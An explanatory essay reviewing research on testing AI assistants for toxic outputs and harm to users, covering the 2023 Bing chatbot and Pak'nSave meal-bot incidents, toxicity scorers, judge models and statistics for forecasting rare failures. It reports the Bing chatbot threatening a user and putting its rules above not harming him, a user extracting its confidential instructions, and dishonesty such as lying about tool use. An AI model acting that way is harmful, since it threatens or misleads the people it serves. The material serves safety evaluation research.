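# Testing AI assistants for toxic outputs and harm to users, before and after release: a research agenda

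## The 2024 proposal and the terms it uses

An AI assistant is a software product that converses with people in ordinary language and may also carry out tasks for them. Examples include ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Each is built around a language model, a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what should come next. The assistant also includes the instructions the company gives the model, the filters that screen inputs and outputs, and any limits on use.

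AI assistants sometimes insult or threaten users, or give them wrong advice. Developers can test how often this happens, but it is harder to find out whether anyone gets hurt as a result. In April 2024 a large group of researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind and Google Research, proposed six lines of research relevant to both questions.

The proposal is a single paragraph in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, a book-length document by Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024). It appears in chapter 11, which discusses what would make a relationship between a person and an assistant inappropriate and names four risks: direct emotional or physical harm to the user, stunted personal growth, emotional dependence, and practical dependence on a service that its developer may withdraw. The proposal's six items concern the first risk. Manzini, Keeling and four colleagues, who wrote the chapter,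 revised it for a conference that autumn as *The Code That Binds Us* (2024), which words the six items slightly differently.

Gabriel and colleagues define an assistant more narrowly than everyday usage does, as an artificial agent that converses in ordinary language and whose function is to plan and carry out a series of steps for a user, in one or more domains, as the user would expect. Because the definition rests on function, an assistant that sends the wrong email is still an assistant, whereas a definition based on capability would have to exclude it. But the definition fits their own examples of harm rather badly, and the looser, everyday sense fits them better. One example was a chatbot attached to a search engine, and another was a product that only turned a list of ingredients into a recipe.

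### The cases from 2023

In February 2023, Microsoft launched a new version of its Bing search engine with a chatbot, available first to people on a waiting list. Within days, some of them were posting hostile replies from the chatbot. Willison (2023) collected several in *Bing*. The most quoted reply went to Marvin von Hagen, a student who had earlier got the chatbot to print its confidential instructions. He asked for its honest opinion of him and whether protecting its rules mattered more than not harming him. The chatbot described him as a potential threat, put its rules first, and added, "I will not harm you unless you harm me first".

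In *Is Bing too belligerent?*, an Associated Press story from the same week, O'Brien reported that the chatbot ended one long conversation by comparing a journalist to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin and claiming to have evidence tying the journalist to a 1990s murder. In *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the first week, Microsoft attributed the problem to chats of 15 or more questions, which could confuse the model, and to the model's tendency to pick up the user's tone. The Associated Press had seen defensive replies after only a handful of questions. Microsoft then capped chats at five turns per session and 50 per day, counting one question and one reply as a turn. In a second post under the same title, it said that only about 1% of conversations ran to 50 messages or more, but that figure doesn't show how many conversations were hostile.

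The other case is from New Zealand, where the supermarket chain Pak'nSave released a "Meal-bot" in June 2023 to help shoppers use up leftovers. Gabriel and colleagues describe its worst suggestion as a drink of chlorine gas. Newshub's *Pak'nSave's AI meal bot suggests recipes for toxic gas and poisonous meals* (2023) correctly identifies the gas as chloramine, which forms when bleach and ammonia mix. Liam Hehir, a political commentator, had seen odd recipes on social media and typed in the two chemicals to see whether a warning would appear. He got a recipe for "aromatic water mix", which the bot suggested serving chilled. Other people got recipes for a sandwich with ant poison and a dish involving methanol, glue and turpentine.

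Pak'nSave's parent company told Newshub that it had built in rules against non-food items. The rules evidently had gaps, though the bot mostly failed to recognise what Newshub's own staff entered. In a disclaimer on the website, the company said that users had to be over 18, that no human reviewed the recipes, and that it did not promise they were fit to eat. PAK'nSAVE's *Savey Meal-bot* (2023), a launch page that the company later updated, gives a total of about 88,300 recipes by the time the chain retired the bot in March 2025, but no count of the dangerous ones.

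These cases show that products from large companies produced such outputs after release. Gabriel and colleagues call them anecdotal and say that they often came from prompting that was "to some extent adversarial". Hehir was testing the bot, and von Hagen had already been probing the chatbot's rules. The reporter's questions about Bing's past mistakes are closer to what an ordinary user might ask. None of the news reports describes an injury.

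The chapter mentions one much more serious case. In early 2023 a man ended his life, apparently after talking with a chatbot for a long period about his fears for the environment. It is uncertain what the conversations contributed to his death.

### The six items

In plain words, and in the order of the April 2024 version, the proposal asks researchers to:

1. test the models behind assistants for their tendency to produce toxic outputs, and reduce these to a minimum before release (a footnote concedes that "minimum" could mean the lowest level technically achievable or the highest that is morally tolerable);
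2. monitor how people and assistants interact, after release or in pilot studies, to learn what toxic content that developers cannot easily prevent does to users, after one exposure or many, in the short and the long term;
3. evaluate how reliable models' facts and reasoning are when they give advice, and how willing people are to follow it;
4. study the harms that come from human-like features, and how such features (a voice or a face, say) alter the harm from toxic content or bad advice;
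5. analyse whether these harms differ between groups of users, and between domains and applications;
6. develop safeguards before release and ways of monitoring after it.

"Toxic" here has nothing to do with poison. It describes text, sound or images that are abusive, threatening, hateful or disturbing.

The later version by Manzini and colleagues keeps all six items and adjusts most of them. Item two now puts pilot studies first and allows monitoring after release "with appropriate consent". The consent condition is the most important change, because a company holds its users' conversations whether or not they have agreed to be research subjects. Item five adds a request for special attention to vulnerable groups and high-stakes uses. That is sensible, but in both versions the researchers admit they have no clear account of who counts as vulnerable and hope that studies of users will supply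 one.

The remaining changes are smaller. Item four now covers whether human-like features "amplify or diminish" the risks, which allows that a warmer assistant might do less damage. Item three now refers to willingness to follow "instructions" rather than "advice". Item six now calls for monitoring "to ensure compliance", probably with the safeguards, though the text doesn't specify. The summary table at the end of the paper omits nearly all of the changes, including the point that users should consent to monitoring after release.

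### Two routes to harm

Both versions trace the danger to two things, disturbing content and bad advice, and these work quite differently.

Disturbing content harms people when they read it, even if they don't believe it or act on it. The reporter whom Bing compared to Hitler presumably didn't think the comparison was fair, and a person can know that a threat comes from a machine and still find it upsetting. In the chapter's more intimate example, someone tells an assistant something they have never felt able to tell another person and gets an offensive reply. Gabriel and colleagues suspect that sound and images would be worse than text because they are more immersive and harder to "unsee". They support this mainly with argument rather than measurement.

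Bad advice does harm only when someone relies on it. The chapter distinguishes false advice, such as a wrong answer about whether a berry is poisonous, from advice that leaves out something the user needed, such as the safety precautions in steps for changing a light bulb. Both kinds can be polite. The recipe for chloramine contained no insult or threat, so a filter that looked only for abusive language would not have caught it.

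So a good score on one kind of test is weak evidence of a good score on the other. A single reply can also cause harm by both routes, when it is appalling to read and dangerous to follow. For example, Manzini and colleagues cite a study in which Replika, a companion chatbot, sometimes answered yes when users asked whether they should harm themselves.

The proposal covers the two routes unevenly. Item two is about the effects of toxic content on people over time. On bad advice, item three deals only with whether people are willing to follow it, and no item covers the later effects on those who do.

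### From a message to an injury

The six items are based on a sequence of events that neither version spells out. A user sends a message, the assistant produces an output, and the user is exposed to it. The user then believes or does something, and harm may follow. Harm means that the user's health, safety, finances or mental state gets worse, so a shocking output is not in itself a harm.

Someone out walking photographs a cluster of dark berries and asks an AI assistant whether they are safe to eat. A blurred photograph, or a question that assumes the answer ("these are bilberries, aren't they?"), may make a mistake more likely. The assistant might reply that they are bilberries when they are deadly nightshade. The walker may never see the reply, because the signal drops or a filter withdraws it. A walker who does read it may eat the berries, look them up, or decide not to trust a chatbot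 on the subject. If the walker eats them, the outcome depends on how many, and on whether a small child ate some too.

For people who ask about a berry that really is poisonous, the chance that a wrong answer ends in illness is a product of four terms:

P(ill through a wrong answer) = P(wrong answer) × P(reads it, given a wrong answer) × P(eats, given that they read it) × P(ill, given that they eat)

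Suppose, for example, that 10,000 people ask an assistant whether some berries are safe to eat, and it wrongly answers "safe" 2% of the time, or 200 times. If 95% of the people given a wrong answer read it (190), one in five of those readers eats the berries (38), and half of those who eat them fall ill, there are 19 cases of illness. If the assistant stays the same but four in five readers trust it enough to eat the berries, there are 76 cases. A laboratory test of the answers would measure the same 2% error rate both times.

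Even the 19 is not quite the number of people the assistant harmed, because some of them might have eaten the berries without asking anybody. A correct answer may also have stopped some of the other 9,800 from eating them.

For disturbing content the chain is shorter, because the fourth link is a reaction and no action is necessary. But the exposure link can still be slippery. At one point Bing produced a toxic answer to the Associated Press and erased it within seconds, as O'Brien reported. A test of the model alone would count that as a toxic output. A test of the finished product might count it or might not, depending on when it looked. A reporter was watching the screen. (The two versions are themselves loose on this point: their main text speaks of testing the models, their summary tables of testing the assistants.)

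The 2023 cases stop at different points in the chain. Hehir's went from message to output to exposure but no further, because he knew what bleach and ammonia do and did not intend to drink the result. Von Hagen read the threat made to him, but Willison does not record in his post how von Hagen reacted.

### Sandbox, pilot study, monitoring

Gabriel and colleagues suggest that the research could take place in a "sandbox environment", but do not define the phrase. It most naturally means a closed setting in which researchers can study an assistant without its outputs reaching the public. One procedure Microsoft used for Bing, described in *The new Bing* (2023), fits this reading. Experts wrote templates for conversations that might turn harmful, and a second program played the user and held those conversations with Bing. GPT-4, the language model on which the new Bing ran, then labelled the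 transcripts, following guidelines that staff had refined until its labels largely agreed with human ones. Because the procedure does not require members of the public to read the outputs, it cannot show how they would react.

Regulators use "sandbox" to mean something else. A regulatory sandbox is a scheme in which an authority lets a company try out a new product for a limited time under supervision, sometimes with certain rules relaxed. Britain's financial regulator opened a well-known one in 2016, and the European Union's AI Act provides for them. These schemes often involve real customers, whom a research sandbox excludes.

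A pilot study tests an assistant on a limited number of real users who have agreed to take part, before general release or alongside it. Bing's preview came close. Microsoft restricted access, called the exercise testing with "a select set of people" in more than 169 countries, and argued that it could not learn what it needed "solely in the lab". That argument has some support, since teams of experts had spent numerous rounds trying to provoke bad behaviour before the preview opened, and Microsoft still describes the trouble with very long chats as something it learned during the preview. But it had also tried a prototype in India earlier, and O'Brien found it unclear how much the company already knew about the chatbot's aggression. As a study of harm, the preview lacked the essential part, a measure of how the hostile answers affected the people who read them. Microsoft's post on the first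 week reported that 71% of ratings on the AI-written answers were a thumbs up, which measures only whether people liked the answers.

Monitoring after release means measuring repeatedly once the public is using the product. It can track the assistant's behaviour or what happens to its users. Microsoft tracked Bing's behaviour by having testers keep attacking it after launch and by updating its measurements whenever the product changed. Item six, which mentions compliance, is mostly about behaviour, and a company can check that from test conversations and stored logs. Item two is about the users, so somebody has to contact them more than once to find out how they are.

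## What makes an output toxic and how toxicity is scored

The first item of the 2024 proposal is for developers to test how readily a model produces toxic outputs, so someone has to decide whether each output is toxic, which isn't always obvious. Bing told von Hagen it would not harm him unless he harmed it first. Most people would call that a threat, though it contained no swear words or insults.

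Social scientists measure a broad, contested concept such as toxicity in two steps. They first settle on a narrower definition, then build an instrument, a procedure that turns a text into a number or a label according to that definition. They can make mistakes at either step. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) applies this scheme to Perspective API, the field's standard instrument for almost a decade.

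### Perspective API

Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched Perspective in 2017 as a free online service. A program sends it a short text and gets back a number between 0 and 1 for toxicity, along with numbers for attributes such as threat, insult and profanity. Newspapers used it to moderate their comment sections, and researchers soon began using it too. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study it, including 61 that use it to evaluate language models. The service will stop on 31 December 2026, and Jigsaw won't help anyone move to a replacement, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

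Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and "likely to make people leave a discussion". Hartmann and colleagues cite evidence against the last part of this definition. When Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues (2025) removed toxic posts from people's social media feeds, those people spent less time there. On Twitter, Saveski and colleagues (2021) found that toxic conversations grew larger and deeper than others. The people under attack may still leave while onlookers join in, and total time spent would still rise. The effect therefore depends on the reader as well as the text. The definition fits a private chat with an assistant even less well, because there are no onlookers and a user who stays for hours may be worse off than one who quits.

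The published definition of toxicity requires both rudeness and an expected effect, but Jigsaw's instructions let the people who labelled the training data mark a comment as toxic for either alone. Perspective also scores each text without information about who wrote it, to whom, or what came before. It scores only the first 501 characters, a limit missing from its documentation. This hardly matters for a short newspaper comment, but an assistant's answer often runs to several paragraphs, and abuse in the last one would not affect the score.

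The numbers are easy to misread. *aiXamine* (2025), which describes a set of safety tests for language models, explains a score of 0.7 as meaning that 7 out of 10 human moderators would consider the text toxic. Hartmann and colleagues argue that the score corresponds to no such frequency. Jigsaw normalised it against a collection in which half the texts were toxic, and hardly any real stream of messages looks like that. Suppose that a score of 0.7 did mean a 70% chance of toxicity in the half-and-half collection. In a stream where only 2% of texts are toxic, the same score would mean

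P(toxic | score of 0.7) = (0.02 × 0.7) / (0.02 × 0.7 + 0.98 × 0.3) ≈ 0.045

or less than 5%. (This assumes that toxic texts still get the same spread of scores as before, and harmless ones too, so that only the mix has changed.) Nor does the number measure severity. A text at 0.9 isn't necessarily nastier than one at 0.6; the model is just more confident about it. Researchers then have to choose a cut-off, and many papers don't report the one they chose.

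Jigsaw also kept retraining the model, usually without announcing it. This did the most visible damage to RealToxicityPrompts, a widely used test that Gehman and colleagues released in 2020. They took about 100,000 sentences from web pages, 25,000 from each quarter of Perspective's scale, and split each into an opening and an ending. A tester gives a language model the openings, has it write new endings, and scores those endings with Perspective. Testers commonly report the share of all endings that score above 0.5, the chance that at least one of 25 endings for an opening does, and the expected maximum toxicity, which is the highest score among the 25 endings, averaged over all openings.

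In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored the same sentences with Perspective in February 2023. The number of openings that counted as toxic had dropped from 21,744 to 11,676. The paper reports this as a 49% drop, though these counts give 46%. They also rescored the old outputs of 37 models on HELM, a public benchmark that had kept each model's score from when it was added. When the models were ranked by their share of toxic endings, 24 changed rank, although only 13 had a new score; the others moved because other models' scores had changed. One OpenAI model rose from 35th to 23rd.

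Jigsaw had good reason to retrain Perspective, since slurs and coded language change. But it didn't let users stay on a fixed version, and it admitted that it could not announce every update. Nobody will be able to rescore texts with Perspective after it shuts down, so Hartmann and colleagues have published its scores for 5.9 million texts as a fixed reference.

Developers used Perspective both to filter their models' training text and to grade the trained models. In Jigsaw's own early tests, Perspective scored "I am a gay man" as toxic. A filter with that fault removes harmless sentences about gay people from the training text, and grading the model with the same tool can't show that they are missing.

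### Why people disagree about toxicity

Perspective learned from people's votes on comments, and any replacement needs human ratings to check it against. Those ratings often conflict.

In *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) give some of the clearest evidence on how raters' backgrounds affect toxicity ratings. They recruited 828 people in the United States to rate 6,822 posts about eight groups, among them Muslims, Black people and women. Each post received six ratings, three from members of the group it was about and three from outsiders. Insiders and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of the posts. Overall, outsiders more often called a post toxic, particularly when it was about women, Jews or LGBTQ+ people, but with posts about Asians they more often missed offence that Asian raters saw. The question probably contributed to these differences, because it asked whether a post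 would be toxic to the group it was about, so outsiders had to guess at other people's reactions.

*Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022), an earlier comparison, found smaller differences. LGBTQ raters called comments toxic more often than a control pool did, while African American raters did not differ significantly from it. Yet on the comments where the pools clearly disagreed, the control pool saw more toxicity than either group. So a rater's background affects their ratings, but knowing their group doesn't tell you whether they will rate a comment as more or less toxic.

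Researchers often report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which takes out the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which two raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random at their usual rates. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The correction is important when toxicity is rare. If 5% of outputs are toxic, a rater who marks everything harmless will agree with an accurate rater 95% of the time, but their kappa will be 0.

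*DisaBench* (2026), a test for harms to disabled people, shows how much a measured harm rate can depend on how disagreements between raters are settled. Pairs of raters labelled 525 model replies as harmful or safe. Their agreement was low (average kappa 0.31), and they disagreed on 143 replies. They labelled 17.5% of the replies they agreed on as harmful. A fifth rater then ruled on the disputed replies, which brought the overall rate to 23.6%. That rate could have been anywhere from about 13%, if the fifth rater had ruled every disputed reply safe, to 40%, if they had ruled every one harmful.

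Disagreement among raters is usually handled by taking an average or a majority vote, which discards information about who disagreed. If 3 out of 12 raters call a comment toxic, they might have missed a joke, or they might be the only three who belong to the group it mocks. In both cases, the average is 25% and the majority label is "not toxic". *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) reports that, for most demographic groups, there were items that the group considered unsafe but the majority label called safe. One remedy, which *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) recommends, is to recruit raters from the communities that a text targets. This gives the most unpleasant reading to the people it is most likely to hurt, so the paper also recommends pay, clear warnings and mental-health support.

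A language model might estimate a group's view instead. In *From Fallback to Frontline*, Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) asked models what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would find a comment toxic, and compared the guesses with ratings from members of each group. A single guess was about as accurate as the average of three to five real ratings, but an average of so few ratings is imprecise. If 30% of a group would call a comment toxic, the average of four people's yes-or-no votes has a typical error of √(0.3 × 0.7 / 4), or 23 percentage points. Amin and colleagues still want human raters for small or very specific groups. Even a perfectly accurate estimate of a group's average view doesn't show how a particular user will take a reply.

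### Judge models and written criteria

The main replacement for Perspective is a judge model, a language model that grades another model's output against written criteria. The judge can read the conversation as well as the reply, and the criteria are usually a list of categories. In an addendum to its GPT-5 system card, the safety document that accompanies a model, OpenAI gave separate scores for categories including hate, threatening harassment, self-harm, mental health and emotional reliance, with higher scores being better. On deliberately difficult conversations, an October 2025 update raised the score for threatening harassment from 0.65 to 0.71 and the score for emotional reliance from 0.51 to 0.98, a difference that would not be visible in a single toxicity score.

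The list also covers problems that a search for rudeness would miss, such as emotional reliance, which a charming reply can encourage. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), emotional reliance includes signs that a user is attached to the model at the expense of relationships, obligations or well-being.

But the developer's policy now defines toxicity, so the definition changes when the policy does. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that readers generally shouldn't compare its results with scores from earlier cards, because policies, graders and datasets change. Perspective has much the same problem, although OpenAI at least announces it. Smaller projects have it too. *TriEval* (Srikantha, Singh and colleagues, 2026) rejected Perspective partly because an outside service might change or go offline, but it used Anthropic's Claude Haiku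 as its judge, which is also an outside service and was one of the four models being compared.

*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) compared LLM judges' toxicity ratings with people's. Fifteen people rated each of 521 sentences from 1 to 7, as did 120 judges, made by combining ten models with four rating scales and three prompts. On average, a judge's mean rating was 0.16 points away from the human mean. Perspective's mean was 0.82 points below the human mean, and that of Detoxify, a free classifier, was 1.03 below. Some of that gap may come from rescaling the classifiers' 0-to-1 outputs to the 7-point scale, especially as Perspective's output doesn't measure severity. Judges that used a scale from −3 to 3 rated toxicity 0.31 points too high on average, perhaps because zero looks like "neutral" rather than "halfway". Longer prompts with examples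 brought the judges' ratings closer to people's.

These were single sentences that another model had written for the purpose, which is an easy test. In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), GPT-5 mini gave the same label as a human for 88% of 900 longer or otherwise varied outputs from nine models. It called 58 harmless texts hateful and 19 hateful texts harmless, so it leaned towards flagging too much. Judges can also be inconsistent. In *Jagged Judges* (2026), from researchers at Meta, nine leading models changed between 2% and 9% of their verdicts after changes that added no information, such as random characters in the prompt. The researchers had picked items on which judges were likely to be unsure, so the figure for ordinary texts may be lower.

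Judge models seem to agree with people much more closely when the questions are concrete. In *SycoEval-EM* (2026), two doctors and a panel of three judge models graded the same 95 conversations between an assistant and a simulated patient. Kappa between each doctor and the panel was about 0.95 on whether the assistant gave in to the patient. It fell to 0.87 with one doctor and 0.77 with the other on whether the assistant had refused appropriately, which takes more interpretation, and the panel graded more leniently than both doctors. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), people and a judge checked replies for particular written violations. Kappa was 0.71 between judge and human, close to the 0.76 between humans, which is about the most agreement one can expect from a judge.

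A model can agree well with human raters and still be biased. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) compared language models with crowd raters on 1.25 million news comments. Among comments that the crowd considered harmless, Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 12% of those without the word "you" and 51% of those that used it four or more times. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10%, respectively. Haiku called "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you". People address each other more often deep in a thread, so Haiku's labels made toxicity appear to rise as threads went on, when by the crowd's labels it fell slightly. Showing Haiku the comment that each reply was answering made the false rise worse. In a smaller sample, a version of Haiku agreed with the crowd better than Google's Gemma model did (kappa 0.31 against 0.26), but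 only Gemma got the direction of the trend right.

Haiku did not over-flag the word "you" in the one set of chatbot dialogues that Yue and Vance examined. Over-flagging it could have been a serious problem for testing assistants, because they use the word in nearly every reply.

### Four hard cases

An assistant helping with a history lesson might quote a slur from an old poster and explain who used it and why. A tool that scores text in isolation can take account only of the words, not the setting. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) tested a similar case, in which replies repeat hateful claims in order to rebut them. Perspective's toxicity score flagged 20% of the rebuttals as hateful and missed 37% of the statements that were hateful. GPT-4 wrongly flagged 9% and missed 20%. Across rebuttals of both hate and misinformation,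 GPT-4 wrongly flagged 16% of those in which it had mistaken quoting for asserting, and 5% of the rest. A judge told that the slur appears in a history lesson should pass the assistant's reply, though a pupil from the group it targets may still find it painful to read.

A user might ask the assistant to play a foul-mouthed pirate captain and insult the crew, with the user as the cabin boy. Detoxify's documentation, which Hartmann and colleagues quote, warns that it scores profanity as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author". Detoxify would therefore rate the scene as highly toxic even though the user asked for it. A judge that is given the request can take it into account. It also needs a rule for when the user's permission no longer applies, because someone who enjoys insults about their character's swordsmanship may not enjoy one about their own weight.

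Suppose a user describes a plan to end their life and the assistant replies, gently and respectfully, that the plan makes sense. The reply isn't rude, so it doesn't meet Jigsaw's definition, but under a self-harm category it is about as bad as a reply can be. Whether a judge marks it that way depends on how strict the judge is. The *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025) reports that in an early version of VERA-MH, a test of how chatbots handle suicide risk, the judge gave its top rating, "Best Practice", 88% of the time, while clinicians gave it 46% of the time. Clinicians chose "Actively Damaging" for 7% of their ratings, and the judge never did. A later validation, *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), found much better agreement with the clinicians' consensus, between 0.78 and 0.82 after correcting for chance, for three different judges. The judge also has to read the whole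 conversation, because OpenAI notes that in some of the harder tests for GPT-6 Astra, typically no single message reveals the user's intent.

In the last case, a user believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts, and the assistant praises them for noticing what everyone else has missed. A definition of toxicity based on whether a comment makes people leave a discussion would not flag this reply, because the praise gives the user a reason to stay. Judges can look for such validation directly. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) includes "Validates Delusion" among its seven criteria, and three judge models reached kappas of 0.56 to 0.75 with a human consensus.

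It is less clear what the assistant should have done instead. The seven criteria seem to be a list of faults, and they include "Challenges", "Provides Non-Referral Advice" and "Continues Conversation". OpenAI published a model answer to a user with the same belief, as an example of its work with more than 170 clinicians. In it, the assistant tells the user outright that no aircraft can steal thoughts, offers a breathing exercise, and invites the user to keep talking. If the criteria are faults, this answer seems to have those three. When OpenAI's own clinicians rated replies about mental health, suicide and emotional reliance as desirable or undesirable, they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

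A score based on rude words would therefore probably rank the history lesson and the pirate as the worst of the four, and the two replies that could endanger someone's life or sanity as the mildest. Such a score is still good for catching open abuse of the kind Bing produced. If a new version of an assistant scores worse than the old one on the same prompts, with the same version of the scoring tool, that is a reason to read its outputs. Scoring by written categories ranks the four cases roughly correctly, at least when the judge is strict and sees the whole conversation. But both kinds of score describe the output, which is an early step in how a message leads to an injury. The crowd workers and clinicians whose ratings underlie these scores were reading text meant for somebody else, so the ratings record their opinions of the text rather than its effect on the person who received it.

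## Estimating before release how often a model will produce toxic outputs

The rate of toxic outputs in a test depends heavily on which messages the testers send. Testers may want to know whether anyone can make the model produce a toxic output at all, or how often it will do so in ordinary use. A determined user might get abuse out of a model that hardly ever insults anyone in ordinary use.

### Difficult prompts

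To find out whether a model can fail, testers collect prompts that are likely to make it fail. OpenAI takes many of its prompts from real conversations in which earlier models replied badly. This is an efficient way to find bad replies. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, reports that GPT-5.4 failed on 1.3% of the difficult prompts about self-harm, so a thousand such prompts would turn up about 13 bad replies. In ordinary use, about 3.7 of its replies in 100,000 broke the self-harm policy, so a thousand ordinary messages would probably turn up none.

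The failure rate on difficult prompts does not predict the rate in ordinary use, as OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) warns. GPT-5.4 failed 21% of the difficult harassment prompts but broke the harassment policy in only 0.063% of ordinary replies, about 330 times less often. Developers can't estimate the ordinary rate by dividing by a fixed ratio, because the ratio varies. For hateful content, it was about 1,000 for GPT-5 and about 150 for GPT-5.4. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, the failure rate on difficult hate prompts halved, from 11.7% to 5.7%, while hateful replies in ordinary use more than tripled, from 11.4 to 39 per 100,000.

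A model's failure rate on difficult prompts can differ from its rate in ordinary use, partly because the ordinary rate also depends on what people ask. OpenAI also runs the difficult prompts without the filters that surround the model in the finished product. In addition, a set of prompts built from old failures tends to make the newest model look safer than it is, because its weak points may lie elsewhere. OpenAI makes a similar point about a set of attacks it designed against earlier models, which predictably did worse on them than GPT-6 Astra did.

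A worse score on difficult tests can also be a false alarm. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a safety document for an August update, compares the new GPT-5.6 Sol with the model it replaced, using simulated conversations that OpenAI designed to be hard. The share of replies that broke the self-harm policy tripled from 3.3% to 9.9%, but OpenAI saw no increase in its online testing. The larger the online test, the more reassuring that result is. In a test of 20,000 replies, a tripling from 5 to 15 bad replies per 100,000 would mean three bad replies instead of one, a difference that could easily be chance.

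### What a clean test can rule out

Suppose that testers send a model ordinary messages and see no toxic output at all. The true rate may still be above zero. If each conversation has the same chance p of producing a toxic output, and the conversations are independent, the chance that all n of them are clean is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test is the one that would give a clean result only 5% of the time:

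(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If a model produces no toxic outputs in n test conversations, the 95% upper bound on its toxic output rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 100,000 clean conversations, the bound is about 0.003%. If people sent the assistant a billion messages a day, and each carried that risk, it could still produce 30,000 toxic replies a day. Lowering the bound to one toxic reply a day would take three billion clean test conversations.

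This bound assumes that the test conversations resemble ordinary use. It also assumes that each reply comes from a separate conversation, since ten replies from one long argument provide less information than single replies from ten different users. Finally, it assumes that the judge catches every toxic output. If the judge misses a fifth of them, the bound rises by a quarter, to 0.00375%.

When a test finds only a few failures, its estimate of the failure rate is imprecise. For example, five toxic replies in 100,000 give an estimated rate of 5 per 100,000, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.6 to 11.7. This imprecision matters for self-harm, where OpenAI reports rates about that low.

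### Extrapolating from a small test

A pass or fail result doesn't show how likely each message is to produce a failure. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so a message that drew a harmless reply in the test might draw a harmful one in 1% of attempts. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call this share the message's elicitation probability, p. They use the test messages' probabilities to estimate the highest p among the many messages that will arrive after release.

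They first turn each p into a score:

score = −ln(−ln p)

This keeps the messages in the same order. A p of 1 in 10,000 becomes −2.2, 1 in 100 becomes −1.5, and 1 in 2 becomes 0.4. The reason for the odd formula is that the highest scores should then fall along a straight line. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century, implies that for a wide class of distributions the following holds approximately near the top of the range:

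ln(share of messages with a higher score) = a × score + b

The researchers fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test. In a test of 1,000 messages, the highest score marks roughly the top 1 in 1,000, and the tenth-highest marks the top 1 in 100. They then extend the line to the share that matches the planned deployment, say 1 in 100,000, and read off the score there. They convert that score back to a probability with p = e^(−e^(−score)).

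Suppose the line passes through a score of −2.0 at 1 in 100 and −1.5 at 1 in 1,000. The worst message in the test then has a p of about 1.1%. Each tenfold increase in the number of messages adds 0.5 to the score, so the forecast for the worst of 100,000 messages is −0.5, which is a p of 19%. We would therefore expect somebody to eventually send a message that fails almost one time in five, even though no message in the test failed more than about once in 90 attempts.

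The same probabilities give the chance that at least one of n replies will show the behaviour:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

With enough messages this can approach certainty even if no single message is very dangerous.

Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, which they put to Anthropic's Claude models. When they used 900 messages to forecast the worst of 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the right answer 86% of the time, compared with 72% across all the test sizes they tried. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off, although the probabilities involved were mostly tiny. Only 34% of the forecasts were too low, and it is better for a safety test to overestimate a risk than to underestimate it. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to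 all the scores, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

To save compute, most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence. In a smaller, more realistic experiment, the researchers sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst message would succeed in more than half of attempts.

The method assumes that messages after release come from the same source as those in the test, so it doesn't account for users who change their approach when one fails. A line through only ten points also depends a lot on which messages were in the test. The researchers checked forecasts only for deployments up to about a thousand times larger than the test, but a billion messages is a million times larger than a test of 1,000. They didn't test the method on insults or threats. It needs only a yes-or-no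 verdict on each reply, so it should work for toxicity too, but its accuracy could differ.

If a message produces a toxic reply once in 100,000 attempts, testers need about 300,000 replies to that message for a 95% chance of seeing a failure. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling to reduce the number of replies needed. Its method alters the model's internal activity to create a less safe version, draws replies from that version, and weights each harmful reply by how likely the original model was to write it compared with the altered one. A reply that the altered version is 1,000 times as likely to write counts as a thousandth of a failure.

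### Replaying past conversations

All these calculations need messages that resemble ordinary use, and a company with an existing assistant has plenty of them. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (June 2026) describes a method for using them, called Deployment Simulation.

Researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, delete everything after each one, and have the new model continue the conversation with its own reply. A judge model checks that reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven are types of disallowed content, such as hate, and the other nine are mostly forms of dishonesty, such as lying about having used a tool. The share of replies the judge flags is the forecast of how often the new model will misbehave after release. A separate automated audit looks for kinds of misaligned behaviour that nobody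 has listed yet. After release, the researchers run the same judge on the new model's real replies and compare the two rates.

Williams and colleagues applied this method to four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, using about 1.3 million conversations. All the conversations came from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and the researchers left out business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attachments. People may well choose a temporary chat, or switch off data sharing, because they want to discuss something painful, so the sample could contain too few conversations about suicide.

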